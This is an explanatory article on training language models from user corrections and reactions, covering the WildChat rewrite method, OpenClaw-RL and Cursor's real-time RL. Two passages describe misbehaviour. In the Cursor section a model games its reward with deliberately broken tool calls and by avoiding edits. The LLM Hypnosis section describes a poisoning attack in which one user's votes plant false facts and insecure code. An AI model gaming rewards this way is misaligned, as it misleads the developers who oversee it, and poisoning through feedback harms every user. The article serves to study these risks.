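| Qwen3-1.7B, maths | 61.4% | 54.3% | 66.1% | **67.8%** |
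| Qwen3-4B, maths | 67.7% | 71.4% | 74.4% | **78.6%** |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.9% | **82.9%** |

In the games, an untrained coach was worse than no coach, and coaching helped only after the coach was trained. In maths, most of the improvement came from having a coach, even an untrained one, and training the coach added only one point for the largest solver. Further rounds of notes also helped. After ten rounds, the 4B solver reached 82.6% in maths, compared with 77.0% when it had twice as much room to reason in a single answer.

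The solver learns nothing permanent, so without the notes it returns to its original performance. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) distills such notes into the model's weights and reports steady improvement over several rounds in text games. Neither project involved human coaches.

### What real users write

Ordinary people correct chatbots, usually without meaning to train them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort users' messages from WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 26.5% of the messages retried an earlier request and included some feedback, and after the fifth turn the share rose to 83%. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. Teachers in the shape-collecting game often praised their learners, but chatbot users have no reason to teach, so they mostly give feedback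 when something is wrong.

Jin and colleagues turn a complaint into a pair of answers. Suppose a user asks for an explanation, gets five paragraphs and writes "no, shorter". The model rewrites its answer in response, and the rewrite becomes the preferred answer, y⁺, while the original becomes the rejected one, y⁻. Training then maximises:

log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log (π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

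Here π_ref is a copy of the model from before training, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pair affects the model. At first the model and its copy are identical, so σ gives 0.5. With β = 1, doubling the short answer's probability and halving the long one's raises the value to 0.8.

With this training alone, one person's request for brevity could shorten everyone's answers, the same problem as with the request for extra M&M's. The researchers therefore have a language model summarise each user's past conversations and include the summary in the input, so the model can learn to write briefly for people who like brevity. Users disagree about length. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred fuller ones.

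### How much the comments helped

The training data for the rewriting method came from 1,268 users. On messages from other conversations, OpenAI's o3 judged whether the learner, again Llama-3.1-8B, gave a better answer than ChatGPT had originally given:

- before training, the learner won 32.5% of the comparisons
- after training on rewrites made without the users' comments, it won 46.3%
- after training on rewrites that used the comments, it won 52.0%

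The comments added 5.7 points, less than a third of the gain, and the rest of the procedure accounted for the remainder. Ten people who compared answers preferred the trained model's to the original Llama's 72.6% of the time. Training on data from 1,268 users worked better than training on a similar amount from only ten.

One weakness is that the users never saw the replies their comments were paired with. The researchers wanted to avoid training on ChatGPT's text, so they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to fit around them. "No, shorter" might therefore follow a reply that was already short. In a separate experiment, comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error" raised average scores on reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but those comments came from simulated users.

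Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without the rewrite. They compare how likely each token of the original answer is with and without the user's next message, o, in the input:

Aᵢ = log [ π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens) ]

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a yes or no answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the model gave the comma after "YES" a probability of 0.6 before reading the complaint and 0.05 after reading it. The comma's score is log(0.05/0.6), or about −2.5, so training makes it much less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.7 to 0.9, its score is about +0.25. Training on the complaint therefore discourages the extra words but not the answer.

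The method also handles messages that aren't feedback. When a user asked for an email and then asked an unrelated question, 27 × 4, the scores stayed close to zero.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, containing about 50,000 exchanges. The gains were mostly small. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9% to 46.1% but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. Training Qwen3-4B to copy ChatGPT's replies in the conversations lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9%, so the improvement did not come from imitation.

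The results with simulated users were more striking. After 50 exchanges with one who liked concise, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original model's over 85% of the time. When the user's preference flipped after 250 exchanges, the model adapted quickly. But Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the answers, and a real person would probably be less consistent.

### Simulated users of a personal assistant

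Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, built a system for training an assistant while people are using it. OpenClaw is an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a user's own computer. After each reply, a judging model votes on whether the user seems satisfied (+1), dissatisfied (−1) or neither (0). If the reply also explains what to change, as in "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a hint. The training loss combines the two:

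loss = loss from the score + loss from the hint

Nearly every reply provides a score, but the score contains little information. The hint, which is used for self-distillation, contains more, but a reply such as "thanks, looks good" doesn't produce one. A bad hint can make training unstable, so the system generates several and chooses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. It also limits how much any single token can change.

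The paper's subtitle is *Train Any Agent Simply by Talking*, but in the experiments Qwen3-32B did all the talking. It played a student who wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The measure was how many sessions passed before the assistant met a user's preference unprompted three times in a row:

| Method | Three users sharing one model | A separate model for each user |
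|---|---|---|
| Score and hint | **10.3** | **15.0** |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes | 14.5 | 15.1 |

For a single user, changing the weights was no faster than keeping notes, and notes are easier to undo. Changing the weights was faster only when three users with compatible wishes shared a model. The tests were also simple, since a response counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens.

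*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated customer in the same way to train a shopping recommender. In a written review, the customer can point out, for example, that a book is on the wrong subject or that they already own it.

### Real users as a source of reward

Cursor has trained its coding model on users' reactions as they worked. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described how the company turns these reactions into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%. The company reports billions of tokens of data per cycle but doesn't give the number of users.

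Because users' reactions become numbers, the model can find ways to avoid bad ones, so the signal can be misleading even when users are honest. Cursor had discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers fixed both problems by changing the reward.

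### Wrong, contradictory and hostile comments

A model that readily follows corrections will also follow wrong ones. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested this by telling a chemistry model that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. It treated the comment as an order to change the answer rather than as evidence that the answer might be wrong. Models are also poor critics of their own work. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), about a third of the hints that models wrote about their own attempts were incorrect or empty.

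Song and colleagues' method has some protection against this, because a program or another model scores each revision. If a bad critique turns a right answer into a wrong one, the revision earns no reward and self-distillation doesn't reinforce it. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check. Jin and colleagues use a reward model, which estimates how good an answer is, to discard rewrites that score below the original, along with other low-quality examples. This filtering raised the gain in their main test from 2.5 points to more than 20. But it also determines which users' comments affect training, so a sensible but unusual request could be lost.

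Kleine Buening and colleagues' method needs less filtering. Trained on randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B still improved slightly on AlpacaEval, to 50.7%, but its score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0% to 13.4%.

Deliberate manipulation is a different problem because a hostile comment can look like an ordinary one. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that one user with no special access could change a model for everybody, using only prompts and up or down votes. The user prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then upvotes that statement. Training on those votes taught models invented facts, insecure coding habits and fake financial news.

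That attack used votes, but a written comment can specify the desired change much more precisely. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish well-meant from hostile feedback. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret each user's message, to give the model a basis for rejecting some requests.
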